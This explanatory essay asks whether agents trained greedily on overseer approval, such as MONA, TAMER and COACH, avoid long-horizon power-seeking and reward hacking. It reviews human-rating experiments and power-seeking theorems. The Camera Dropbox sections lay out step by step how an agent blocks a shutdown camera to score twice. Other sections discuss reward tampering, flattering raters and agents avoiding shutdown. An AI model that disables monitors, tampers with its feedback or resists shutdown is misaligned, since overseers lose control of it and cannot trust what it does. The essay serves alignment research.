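# Can Greedy Policies Learned from Human Judgments Avoid Long-Horizon Instrumental Incentives?

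## The proposal and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and shifts toward the behavior that has brought the most reward. Training ordinarily credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, even those that arrive hundreds of steps later. Agents can therefore learn clever strategies that nobody taught them. They can also learn to cheat, because an early action that looks harmless may bring reward later by defeating whatever measures success.

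One proposed remedy is for the agent's foresight to come from an overseer, which can be a person, a group or another model. The overseer judges each action by how much it seems to help or harm long-run prospects, and the agent takes the action the overseer rates highest, without ever adding up scores over many steps. Supporters hope that such an agent would have less reason to gather power or corrupt its feedback than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and that it could still do useful work on long tasks.

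### A box, a hole and a camera

*A toy model of the control problem* (Stuart Armstrong, 2015) illustrates most of the issues in this debate with a robot that pushes boxes around a grid. Its designers want one box in a hole, and a camera looking along the bottom row triggers a switch-off when a box goes in. The robot receives its reward with probability 0.99 for one box and 0.9999 for two, so it has a slight incentive to push in extra boxes. Because the camera would stop it after the first, its best plan starts with pushing a box in front of the camera. Armstrong pointed out that the robot can learn this by trial and error, without a model of the camera.

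*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, turned the puzzle into a game called Camera Dropbox. The game uses a four-by-four grid, with the hole in the bottom left corner and the camera in the bottom right. Each box in the hole adds 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. An episode, or one run of the game, lasts at most 50 steps. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box dropping into the hole, so normally only one box can score.

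Partway through one possible episode, a box is directly above the hole, the agent is directly above that box, and a second box is just to the right of the first. A single push down would complete the task as the designers intended. But the agent could instead step right and push the second box down into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera. It could then go back and push the first box into the hole on the fifth step. The blocked camera doesn't detect this, so the episode continues. The agent can then walk around to the far side of the blocking box and push it into the hole too, on the ninth step.

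### Putting numbers on it

The *state* is the arrangement of the agent and boxes, an *action* is a move the agent can make, and a *policy* is a rule for picking an action in every state. A *step* is one action, and it ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Here a step is moving one cell. In a coding task it might be submitting a whole program, and a method that works step by step cannot control what happens within a step.

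The *reward* is the number the agent receives for a step, which is −0.01 for walking and 0.99 for a push that drops a box into the hole. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode. It is 0.99 for the direct route and 2 − 0.09 = 1.91 for the nine-step route.

Many systems shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, gamma (γ), between 0 and 1, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, the nine-step route is worth about 1.03, still slightly better than pushing the box in at once. At 0.8, it drops to about 0.53 and the direct push is better. At 0, only the present step counts, and the first move of the long route is worth −0.01.

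The remaining definitions are simpler without discounting. The *value* of a state, V, is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The position above has a value of 0.99 if the agent always takes the direct route, and 1.91 under the best possible policy, whose value is written V\*. The *Q-function* Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best possible policy. Stepping right has a Q\* of 1.91, because it gives a reward of −0.01 and leads to a position with a V\* of 1.92. Pushing the box in has a Q\* of 0.99, because the episode then ends.

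The *optimal advantage* of an action is A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). The best action scores 0, and every worse action scores below 0 by the return it gives up. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, illustrate how this differs from reward with two short paths through a task where each move has a reward of −1. Both paths have a summed reward of −2. One is the best possible play, while the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than it needed to be, so their summed advantages are 0 and −4.

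All of these quantities depend on the reward used. An overseer who wants a single box delivered would see the step to the right as a detour that loses 0.02, because it takes one step out and one step back. The overseer's score for an action is its *judged advantage*, which many authors call approval.

| Move | Reward on this step | Q\* for recorded reward | A\* for recorded reward | Judged advantage |
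|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box in | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Step right, toward the second box | −0.01 | 1.91 | 0 | −0.02 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the action with the highest Q\*, so it steps right. A *greedy policy* takes the highest-scoring action in the current state and gives no weight to scores at later steps. A greedy agent that uses the scores in the last column pushes the box in. One that uses the A\* column blocks the camera, as the ordinary agent does, because choosing greedily on exact advantages reproduces the best long-run play. The protection here therefore comes from whose estimate of the future the agent uses, since greediness alone provides none.

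It is enough that the step to the right looks like a waste of time to the overseer, who doesn't need to suspect anything about the camera. Farquhar and colleagues stress that their method is meant to prevent cheating that the overseer could not detect.

They write the score a little differently, as the immediate reward plus an estimate of future prospects. If that estimate is based on the intended task, the push gets 0.99 + 0 = 0.99 and the step right gets −0.01 + 0.98 = 0.97. Subtracting the state's intended value of 0.99 from both gives 0 and −0.02 again, so the ranking is the same.

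If the agent happens to complete the whole nine-step trick while exploring at random, ordinary reinforcement learning passes the two points back to earlier steps in the episode, so the step to the right becomes more likely. *Myopic training* reinforces each action only by the score it receives at that step. In one implementation, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes before updating the agent. The update for the step to the right then uses only that step's score of −0.02, however well the episode ended.

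### What the agent stands to gain

Pushing a box into the bottom row earns nothing by itself and is worth doing only because it lets the robot score with two boxes later. This kind of gain is an *instrumental incentive*, meaning that the agent benefits from something only because it helps with later aims. Some things help with nearly any aim, such as money, access to computers, influence over people, or not being switched off. *Power-seeking* means acquiring or protecting such things. Armstrong's robot does this on a small scale when it blocks the camera, which keeps it running.

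*Reward tampering* means raising the recorded feedback by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the task. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists three forms: rewriting the code of the reward function, influencing the people whose feedback trains it, and manipulating its inputs. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) treat the manipulation of inputs as a special kind of gaming, in which false input fools the reward function. The blocked camera in Camera Dropbox is close to this but does not quite fit, because the reward function still counts boxes correctly and the agent disables the device that would have stopped it. The broader definition above covers both false input and the blocked camera.

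*Reward hacking* is undesired behavior that scores well. Farquhar and colleagues divide it by the number of steps involved. *Multi-step reward hacking* needs at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone, such as blocking the camera and then scoring twice. *Single-step reward hacking* needs only one action. The standard example is a chatbot that earns a high rating for a reply by telling a user what the user already believes. Myopic training does not remove the incentive for that reply, because the agent still gains from making its current action look as good as possible, including by misleading the overseer about it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because they expect designers to choose steps small enough to judge.

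### Where the idea comes from

The idea of learning greedily from human judgments is older than the concern that AI agents might seek power. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train an agent to play Tetris by signaling approval or disapproval of its moves. The agent learned to predict these signals and chose the move with the highest predicted approval. It ignored later signals, on the assumption that the trainer had already taken long-term effects into account. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" as a safer alternative to goal-directed ones. Farquhar and colleagues presented their version, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

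The follow-up post *MONA three month later* compares MONA to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method in which people typically rate a chatbot's individual responses and training pushes the chatbot toward higher ratings. Unlike that method, MONA can also optimize a reward from the environment over a limited horizon.

### Training, reasoning and effects

Discussions of myopia often conflate three claims. The first is that training gives an action no credit for later scores. The second is that the trained agent does not reason about the long run. The third, which people care about most, is that the agent's behavior has no dangerous long-run effects. None of these claims guarantees the next.

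The claim about training is the easiest to establish because anyone can check it in the code, but it reveals little about how the resulting agent chooses its actions. A language model trained to predict one word at a time can still write coherent paragraphs because it has learned patterns from text written by people who plan. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe how their own method might fail. An agent could reason about its goals and situation, then choose a single action that commits its later selves to a course serving those goals. Nothing in the training rewards this, but an agent that does well in other respects might also think this way, and its goals need not match its reward.

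Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same distinction, starting from what a trained system might come to pursue. The system might pursue reward over the whole episode, or only the return credited to its current action, which would leave it indifferent to how its other actions score. The essay suggests that MONA could be used to produce the second kind of system deliberately. Whether training would produce it is an empirical question, so *myopic reasoning* needs evidence separate from any fact about the training rule.

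An agent without any foresight can still do lasting damage. A single large action may be enough, or the overseer may be wrong. Suppose an overseer mistakenly thinks the bottom row is the quickest way to the hole and gives top marks for pushing the second box down. The agent then blocks the camera without planning to. If its score includes the game's immediate reward, it may go on to collect a second point once that takes only a single push. Farquhar and colleagues concede in an appendix that a short-sighted agent can reach the setup for a reward hack by accident and then exploit it. They think this is much less dangerous than a search for such hacks, because long schemes that look good and turn out badly are hard to hit by luck. That seems right if the agent has to rely on luck, but it is less reassuring when an overseer's mistakes are all in the same direction.

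### Short-sighted in use, far-sighted in content

Without the overseer, an agent trained greedily on the game's own reward would hardly play. When the nearest useful push is three moves away, every available move earns −0.01, so the agent has no reason to prefer one direction over another. The overseer provides that reason by scoring a move toward the right spot above a move away from it, which requires judging what should happen several steps later.

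The agent is trained to maximize only the immediate score for each action, but that score reflects the overseer's judgment of the action's long-term effects. Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward" and distinguish it from "foresight-via-optimization", which ordinary reinforcement learning relies on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm discovers which actions lead to later reward and reinforces them, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Their method removes foresight-via-optimization and keeps foresight-via-reward. The agent can still follow long plans, provided each action looks worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it.

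The difficulty is that if an overseer believes an assistant with more money and wider computer access will get more done, the judged advantage of acquiring them is positive, and a greedy agent will acquire them. The overseer now does the instrumental reasoning, one may hope with ordinary human scruples and a sense of when to stop.

The arrangement also depends on how the overseer sets the scores. *Outcome dependence* is the degree to which a score rests on what happened after the action rather than on what the overseer foresaw. An overseer who waited for each episode to finish and then copied the recorded total would give the step to the right 1.91 and the direct push 0.99. Myopic training on those scores would teach the agent to block the camera, one step at a time. *MONA three month later* rules out even a very accurate simulation of the future if the overseer rates the simulated outcome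 instead of the action. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) adds that approval gives little protection when the agent can plan over many steps to influence it, so the proposal also needs the short horizon.

Knox and Stone assumed in 2008 that people already look ahead when they rate an action. If people do not, the greedy agent has no other source of foresight.

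## Studies of what human ratings of actions contain

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) argued that TAMER could rely on the trainer to look ahead. An attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects and respond within seconds, so the agent does not have to work out which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a reward.

Knox and Stone's Tetris agent gave encouraging first results, clearing an average of 65.89 lines in its third game. They compared it with four methods that learned without a trainer. At that stage, one of these cleared 5 lines and the others were still playing at random. Their 2009 instructions gave trainers about ten minutes to practice and fifteen to train the agent. But the agent soon stopped improving, while one of the other methods cleared more than 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games.

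A Tetris move matters mostly because of how it affects later moves, so a greedy agent could hardly have done this well if the ratings had reflected only immediate results. But the ratings need not have required much foresight, since a trainer who approved of tidy stacks might have produced the same agent.

### Why adding up approval goes wrong

Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) found that agents that added up human feedback over many steps did worse than greedy ones, though they should do at least as well if human feedback worked like ordinary reward. The paper first examined records from 27 people who had trained Tetris agents and 19 who had trained agents on "mountain car", a task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other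 gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive than negative feedback.

This generosity causes trouble when an agent can repeat a loop. Suppose a robot walks a four-step loop, and its trainer gives +1 for three of the steps and −1 for the fourth. Each lap earns 2 points. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the robot can earn no more points, and an agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum will never go there. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. Mild discounting does not reliably remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the loop forever at an average of 0.5 points per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 points, which can easily exceed what the trainer gives for finishing.

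Knox and Stone took the feedback models learned from 19 people who had trained agents on the mountain car task and used each model as the reward function for a reinforcement learning agent. With no discounting (a discount factor of 1), all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, failing to reach the goal within 400 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted approval at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, even though they performed worse on the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the undiscounted agents, and all five were going around in circles.

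However, these trainers had taught a greedy agent and may have adapted their feedback to it. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each trained an agent that used one of five discount factors from the start. The agents had to navigate a 30-cell maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. They reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose. The difference between factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. After training, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop with positive total feedback.

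An exact optimal advantage function cannot contain such a loop, because no action scores above 0. The trainers were therefore not giving exact optimal advantages, though they may have been giving something similar with encouragement added. Adding the same bonus to every action in a state does not change which action scores highest, so it does not affect a greedy agent. But an agent that sums its scores collects the bonus at every step. Later theorems about using advantages as rewards make this difference precise.

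The experiments therefore show that greedy learning copes better with generous trainers. They are weaker evidence than they may seem that ratings accurately reflect long-run value. The result also depends on the task. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) made tasks continue after the agent reached the goal, so finishing no longer cut off its reward. Far-sighted agents could then learn successfully from human feedback. Positive feedback still caused problems when the agents updated their estimates mainly for nearby states, as learners in larger environments may have to.

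### Feedback that depends on the learner

Animal trainers often reward a clumsy first attempt and expect more later. Knox and Stone suspected that people treat artificial agents the same way, but had not tested it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog.

Participants on Mechanical Turk had to teach the dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green cells. They rated every step on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (strong praise). The dog followed a script. In the first two episodes, it either walked through the green cells, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the roundabout route. The experimenters compared ratings of the first step in that episode, which was the same action in the same place for every participant.

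| Earlier behavior | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog was improving | 9.8 | 24 |
| Roundabout, so the dog was unchanged | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best, so the dog was getting worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to approve of the step when it was an improvement and disapprove otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the advantage of an action over the learner's current policy π, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). This has the same form as the optimal advantage, but because π is the current policy, it measures how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behavior.

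The ratings match advantage only partly. When a dog repeats what it always does, its action has an advantage of exactly 0 over its current policy, yet people gave the unchanged dog −18.3 on average. The dog that was getting worse should have received the lowest rating, but its average was higher than the unchanged dog's, though not significantly. Participants seem to have reacted both to improvement and to how far the route fell short of the best one. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the published account does not give the number of participants.

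MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this kind of feedback. It makes an action more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one, without learning to predict ratings. If the ratings equal the advantage over the current policy, COACH converges to a policy whose expected long-run return no small change can improve. The trainer has to estimate the current policy by watching the agent. COACH also lets a rating influence somewhat earlier decisions, so its training is not strictly myopic.

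### Fitting one function to a shifting baseline

A greedy agent like the one in the previous section needs a stored score for each action, and such scores are hard to fit when ratings depend on the learner's current behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three actions, which might have long-run values of 0, 5 and 10. While the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one is 5 points better than usual and gets praise. Once the learner has adopted the best action, the middle one is 5 points worse than usual and gets criticism, even though its advantage under the optimal policy was −5 all along.

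Averaging the two ratings would give the middle action a score of 0, but comparing ratings given at different times is a greater danger. The best action's rating may be +10 when the agent first tries it, then fall toward 0 as the action becomes routine. If the agent has stored an early +5 for the middle action and a recent 0 for the best one, it will go back to the middle action. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case with a physical robot in which TAMER can unlearn a behavior because the trainer gradually stops praising it. TAMER gives more weight to recent ratings, which helps only if the trainer has also rated the alternatives recently.

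An overseer could avoid part of the problem by scoring all the available actions at once, because subtracting the same baseline from every score leaves their order unchanged. But the learner's policy also affects what happens after each action. A shortcut along a ledge may be the best route for a sure-footed robot and the worst for a clumsy one. An overseer who judges actions for the current learner may therefore rank them differently from one who assumes the learner will act perfectly afterward, and both rankings can be sensible.

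### Comparing two paths

Asking people which of two paths they prefer avoids the need to choose a scale for praise, but it still requires an assumption about what makes them prefer one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared two such assumptions. Both use the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), to turn a difference in scores into a probability.

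The usual assumption is that people compare *partial return*, the sum of rewards within each path segment:

P(first preferred) = logistic(partial return of first − partial return of second)

The alternative is that they compare *regret*, which measures how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. It is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, or the summed optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

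P(first preferred) = logistic(regret of second − regret of first)

The two short paths from the previous section show how partial return and regret differ. Each is two moves long, with a partial return of −2. Suppose both start five moves from the goal, where V\* is −5. The good path ends three moves from the goal, where V\* is −3, and the bad path ends seven moves from it, where V\* is −7. When each action has only one possible result, regret equals the starting value minus the sum of the partial return and the ending value. The good path's regret is therefore −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the bad path's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The good path's probability of being preferred is logistic(0), or 50 percent, under partial return and logistic(4), or about 98 percent, under regret.

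Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to see which assumption describes people better. They designed the game so that bad behavior was easy to recognize but the best move was often hard to find. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and moves had small costs that depended on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these rules by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers kept 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

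The measure of fit was cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to people's actual answers. On held-out data, regret had a loss of 0.57, partial return 0.62, and guessing 0.69. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57, 54 and 50 percent for the answer people gave. Regret fitted best, but it left much of the variation unexplained.

More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return. People's choices still varied with how much each path improved or worsened the vehicle's prospects (correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), so they were taking account of something beyond the rewards on the screen. The regret model also worked better with small sets of preferences, though both models led to near-optimal behavior when given enough data. The partial return model needed a second round of comparisons, which the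 researchers had collected specifically to improve its performance. Without them, it led to behavior worse than random.

This is the best evidence here that human judgments resemble advantages, but it doesn't show whether people were judging decisions or outcomes. Actions in the delivery game had deterministic results, so a good decision always led to a good position. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a poor decision with a good outcome, and an overseer in the greedy scheme should rate the decision. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either one, depending on their training and the question they are asked.

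### Changing how people judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) later tested whether designers can teach people to judge in the way an algorithm assumes. They used a similar delivery game and randomly assigned participants to an intervention or a control group. The interventions were displaying each path's partial return or regret, training people to calculate it, and changing the wording of the question.

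| Intervention | Participants per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Train in one game, test in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Significant but small | Small, not significant |

Displaying the quantity is a proof of concept, because designers who could compute it would already know the reward function they were trying to learn. The failure of regret training to carry over to a new game matters more in practice. Participants in that group reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret tired them. Training also had less room to help, because untrained participants in the new game already fit the regret model better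 than participants trained on partial return fit the partial return model. People seem to find it easier to approximate regret intuitively than to calculate it.

Another experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random location, which separated good decisions from lucky results. Ten people answered each version of the question. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" did not significantly shift answers toward regret. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to make them weigh where the vehicle ended up, but it shifted answers toward regret. It is therefore unclear how reliably instructions can make an overseer disregard luck.

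People may also rate actions differently when they know what the ratings are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people often adjusted their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgment, when they believed those answers would train a system. This might help the greedy proposal if raters think harder about consequences, but it also means a rating can reflect what someone wants to teach as well as what they think the action is worth.

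### When the rater cannot foresee the effects

In all the experiments with mazes, dogs and delivery vehicles, people knew the goal, could see the layout, and could usually trace an action's consequences by eye. The researchers knew the rewards, so in the preference studies they could compute the correct regret and check people's answers against it. When an overseer judges a plan for a large software system or a request for wider access to a company's computers, the overseer cannot trace the consequences by eye, and researchers do not know the rewards they would need to check the judgment.

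The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal from suboptimal behavior. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where people have less expertise, and they say in their 2023 paper that regret does not describe human preferences universally. An overseer who cannot foresee an action's effects may give a useful but unfamiliar action a low score, in which case the agent loses a good option. The overseer may also give a harmful action a high score because it resembles useful ones, and the greedy agent will then take it. None of these studies measured how often people make either mistake when the effects are hidden from them, and none asked people to rate actions that gain money, access or influence for use much later.

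Data selection adds to the uncertainty. Knox and colleagues excluded participants who did poorly on a comprehension test and anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. These exclusions make sense for comparing two formulas for human preference, but they also remove some of the misjudgments that a greedy agent would have followed.

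## Mathematical results on one-step and long-horizon choice

Suppose an overseer gave every action its exact optimal advantage under some reward the overseer has in mind. An agent that saw only these scores and took the top-scoring action at each step would behave exactly like one that knew the reward and planned over the whole future.

### Exact scores already contain the long run

The proof needs two facts. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, s′, and a state's value is the value of its best action:

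Q\*(s, a) = expected value of r + γV\*(s′)

V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) over the available actions

Suppose the agent starts in s₀ and always takes the action with the highest Q\*. Then V\*(s₀) equals the expected value of r₀ + γV\*(s₁), and substituting for V\*(s₁) in the same way gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V\*(s₂). After t steps, the remaining term is γᵗV\*(sₜ), which approaches zero as t grows if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. The greedy agent's expected return therefore equals V\*(s₀), the highest any policy can achieve. The same holds for an agent that acts greedily on A\*, because A\* ranks the actions in each state in the same order as Q\*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives a full proof and credits the result to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s.

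Without discounting, the argument also requires a penalty for delay. If a robot gets 1 point for reaching a goal and no penalty for walking, a step in the wrong direction doesn't reduce the reward it can still get, because it can always turn back. Every such step has an advantage of 0, so a greedy robot that breaks ties badly may wander forever. The penalty of 0.01 per step in Camera Dropbox prevents this.

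### Using the scores as rewards

Knox and Stone's agents repeatedly moved in loops when they added up human approval over many steps. Knox and colleagues later showed when adding up approval is harmless. Their Theorem 3.1 applies to any scoring function whose highest score in every state is 0.

No score is above 0, so no sum of scores can be above 0 either. Every state also offers an action that scores exactly 0, so an agent can keep taking such actions and collect a total of 0. The best possible total from every state is therefore 0. If an ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives the scores g(s, a) as its rewards, the long-run value of an action is

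g(s, a) + γ × 0 = g(s, a)

The far-sighted agent thus ranks actions by their immediate scores, as the greedy agent does. The discount factor multiplies 0, so changing it does not affect the ranking.

Exact optimal advantages meet the condition by definition. Training an ordinary agent on A\* therefore gives the same set of optimal policies as training it on the hidden reward. This property is called policy invariance.

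It implies that if the overseer in Camera Dropbox wants one box delivered and gives exact judged advantages for that task throughout the episode, an agent that adds up those scores over all 50 steps still pushes the first box straight into the hole. This is because the detour toward the camera starts with a score of −0.02, and no later score can be positive to make up for it. A long-horizon agent does block the camera when its reward is the game's recorded points instead of this overseer's exact judgment.

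Knox and colleagues connect their theorem to a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who showed that designers can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, without changing which policies are optimal. The additions cancel from one step to the next and leave only a term that depends on the starting state. Choosing V\* as Φ turns the reward into r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), whose expected value is A\*(s, a). The immediate reward then contains all the information about the future that the agent needs. On 100 randomly generated grid tasks, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, even when the researchers had estimated those advantages from simulated preferences. A greedy agent skips this learning because it just takes the action with the highest advantage.

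Scores learned from comparisons rarely have a maximum of exactly 0. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which of two equally long paths a person should prefer, so the data don't determine that constant. If the constant gives some loop a positive total, an agent that maximizes the sum of scores will keep looping, as before. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task even when it ought to continue.

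Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks. The greedy and summing agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could tell which agent would do better from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the task ought to end. The differences disappeared when they subtracted each state's top score from all of that state's scores, which restores the condition of the theorem.

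The theorem also gives a new way to interpret chatbot fine-tuning. The usual methods treat each response as a complete task, which amounts to setting γ to 0, even though the conversation continues. This is hard to justify if raters' preferences reflect reward, because shortening the horizon usually changes the best policy. But if their preferences reflect optimal advantage, γ has no effect, so training with γ = 0 may still produce a chatbot that pursues whatever its raters think is best for the whole conversation.

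### Every scoring function matches some reward

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is skeptical of myopic training, has argued in the opposite direction, from scores to rewards. Take any scoring function M(s, a), wherever it came from, and define the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and it is 0 if the task has ended. M is then the optimal Q-function of R. Moving the last term to the other side and averaging over possible next states gives

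M(s, a) = expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γ max M(s′, a′)

Q\* satisfies the same equation, and when γ is below 1 it is the only function that does. If two functions satisfied the equation and differed by at most D, with D the largest gap between them, their right-hand sides would differ only in the final term, which is multiplied by γ, and so by at most γD. Each function equals its right-hand side, so D can be no larger than γD, which means D must be 0.

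This example of the conversion uses γ = 0.9. An overseer scores "work" at 5 and "gather resources" at 8. Working ends the task, while gathering resources leads to a second state, where the best action scores 9 and ends the task.

| Action | Score M | Best score in the next state | Implied reward | Long-run value of that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gather resources | 8 | 9 | 8 − 0.9 × 9 = −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8 |
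| Best action after gathering | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A greedy agent gathers resources because the overseer scores that action highest, at 8 versus 5. An agent that maximizes the implied reward over the long run also gathers them. In terms of that reward, gathering is purely instrumental, since it loses 0.1 immediately and helps only through what comes next.

The equivalence is about which behavior is optimal, not how easily training finds it. An agent trained on the implied reward has to discover that a small loss now leads to 9 points later, while the greedy agent can read the score of 8 directly. Finding the highest-scoring action may also be impractical when there are too many actions to check. Ngo still expects that anyone who can calculate good scores could construct a nearly equivalent reward.

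These results mean that shortening the horizon does not change the best behavior if the scores are exact and the agent cannot influence them. Any safety benefit has to come from errors in the scores, the agent's influence over its feedback, or limits on what the overseer can foresee. When scores can be influenced, an agent that maximizes their sum gains by traveling to a state where it can inflate them, while a greedy agent gives that state no weight until it gets there. Limited foresight matters in Camera Dropbox, where an overseer who has never thought of blocking the camera cannot approve a step on the grounds that it leads to blocking it.

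### What the power-seeking theorems count

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) argues that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. Since every scoring function corresponds to a reward function, most scoring functions may favor power too, but this inference depends on what "most" means in the paper.

They start with an environment that has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed rules for moving between them. They leave the reward open and ask how the optimal policy changes as the reward attached to each state varies. A state's power, in their definition, is

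(1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front turns a long-run total into something like an average reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the expected maximum of two such numbers is 2/3.

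"Most" here refers to the versions of a reward function produced by shuffling its rewards among states. In the situations the theorems cover, at least as many of these versions favor the action that keeps more options open as favor the alternative. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, suppose the character can die at once or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple, and these three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and survival is best in four.

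Some of these results hold for any discount factor, but they require a strict symmetry in which the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other. This condition is easier to meet for agents that maximize average reward over an endless future. They tend to end up in whichever part of the environment has more places to settle. They also tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is usually a single state with no exit.

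Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. The theorems count every shuffled version of a reward function equally, which is a mathematical convention and not how designers choose rewards. They also describe optimal policies, while trained agents are rarely optimal in complex environments. Finally, seeking power is not always optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's small environments, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3, but it is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

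An agent's choice at a fork in a corridor can depend on its horizon. Going left leads to room A, where the agent stays. Going right leads to a hallway, from which the agent can settle in room B or room C. All four places have independent random rewards drawn from the same distribution. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it settles, so it goes right about two-thirds of the time, because two of the three rooms are on that side. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the agent compares only the rewards of room A and the hallway, so it goes right half the time. Turner and colleagues make the same observation about γ = 0 in a similar environment.

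Alexander Turner responded to Ngo's equivalence with an example in which each *action*, instead of each state, gets an independent random score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. At the fork, it goes right half the time, however many rooms lie beyond the hallway. By the equivalence, those scores are the optimal Q-function of some reward. But an agent that acts at random has no tendency to seek power, so the equivalence alone can't establish one. Turner concluded that any argument about approval has to use specific facts about how the overseer arrives at it.

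The two results are compatible because random scores imply unusual rewards. At the fork, the implied reward for going right is its score minus γ times the better of the two scores available in the hallway. With random scores between 0 and 1, the amount subtracted averages two-thirds of γ. This penalty equals the discounted value of the options beyond, so it cancels the incentive to go right to reach them. Shuffling rewards among states does not systematically create such penalties.

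The implied reward may not be of the kind the theorems cover. The theorems are about rewards that depend only on states, but an overseer can give scores of 5 and 8 to two actions that lead to the same state. No reward based only on states can reproduce that difference, because both actions would have the same future, as Turner also pointed out. The theorems therefore can't be applied directly to Ngo's reward.

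Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the theory to agents that are not optimal. It requires that the decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that every setting that makes it choose from a small set A has n distinct reshufflings that make it choose from a larger set B. At least n times as many settings then lead to B as to A. Turner and Tadepalli use the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge* to show that the result depends heavily on what the sets contain.

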